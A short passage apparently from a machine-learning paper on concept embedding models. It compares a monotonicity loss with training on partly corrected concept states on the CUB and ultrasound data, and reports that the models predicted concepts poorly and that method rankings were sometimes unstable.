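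The ultrasound result is harder to apply to other models. The training losses differed from L_mono, and the models predicted the concepts badly, often worse than guessing the most common value. In some comparisons, the ranking of the two methods reversed when the researchers used the other model's starting prediction.

As a simpler alternative to L_mono, they also trained on CUB with the ordinary label loss in partly corrected states. This resembles RandInt, the random corrections that CEMs receive in training. The alternative never reduced harm on the validation images, but it lowered the loss after partial corrections by 0.005 to 0.007.
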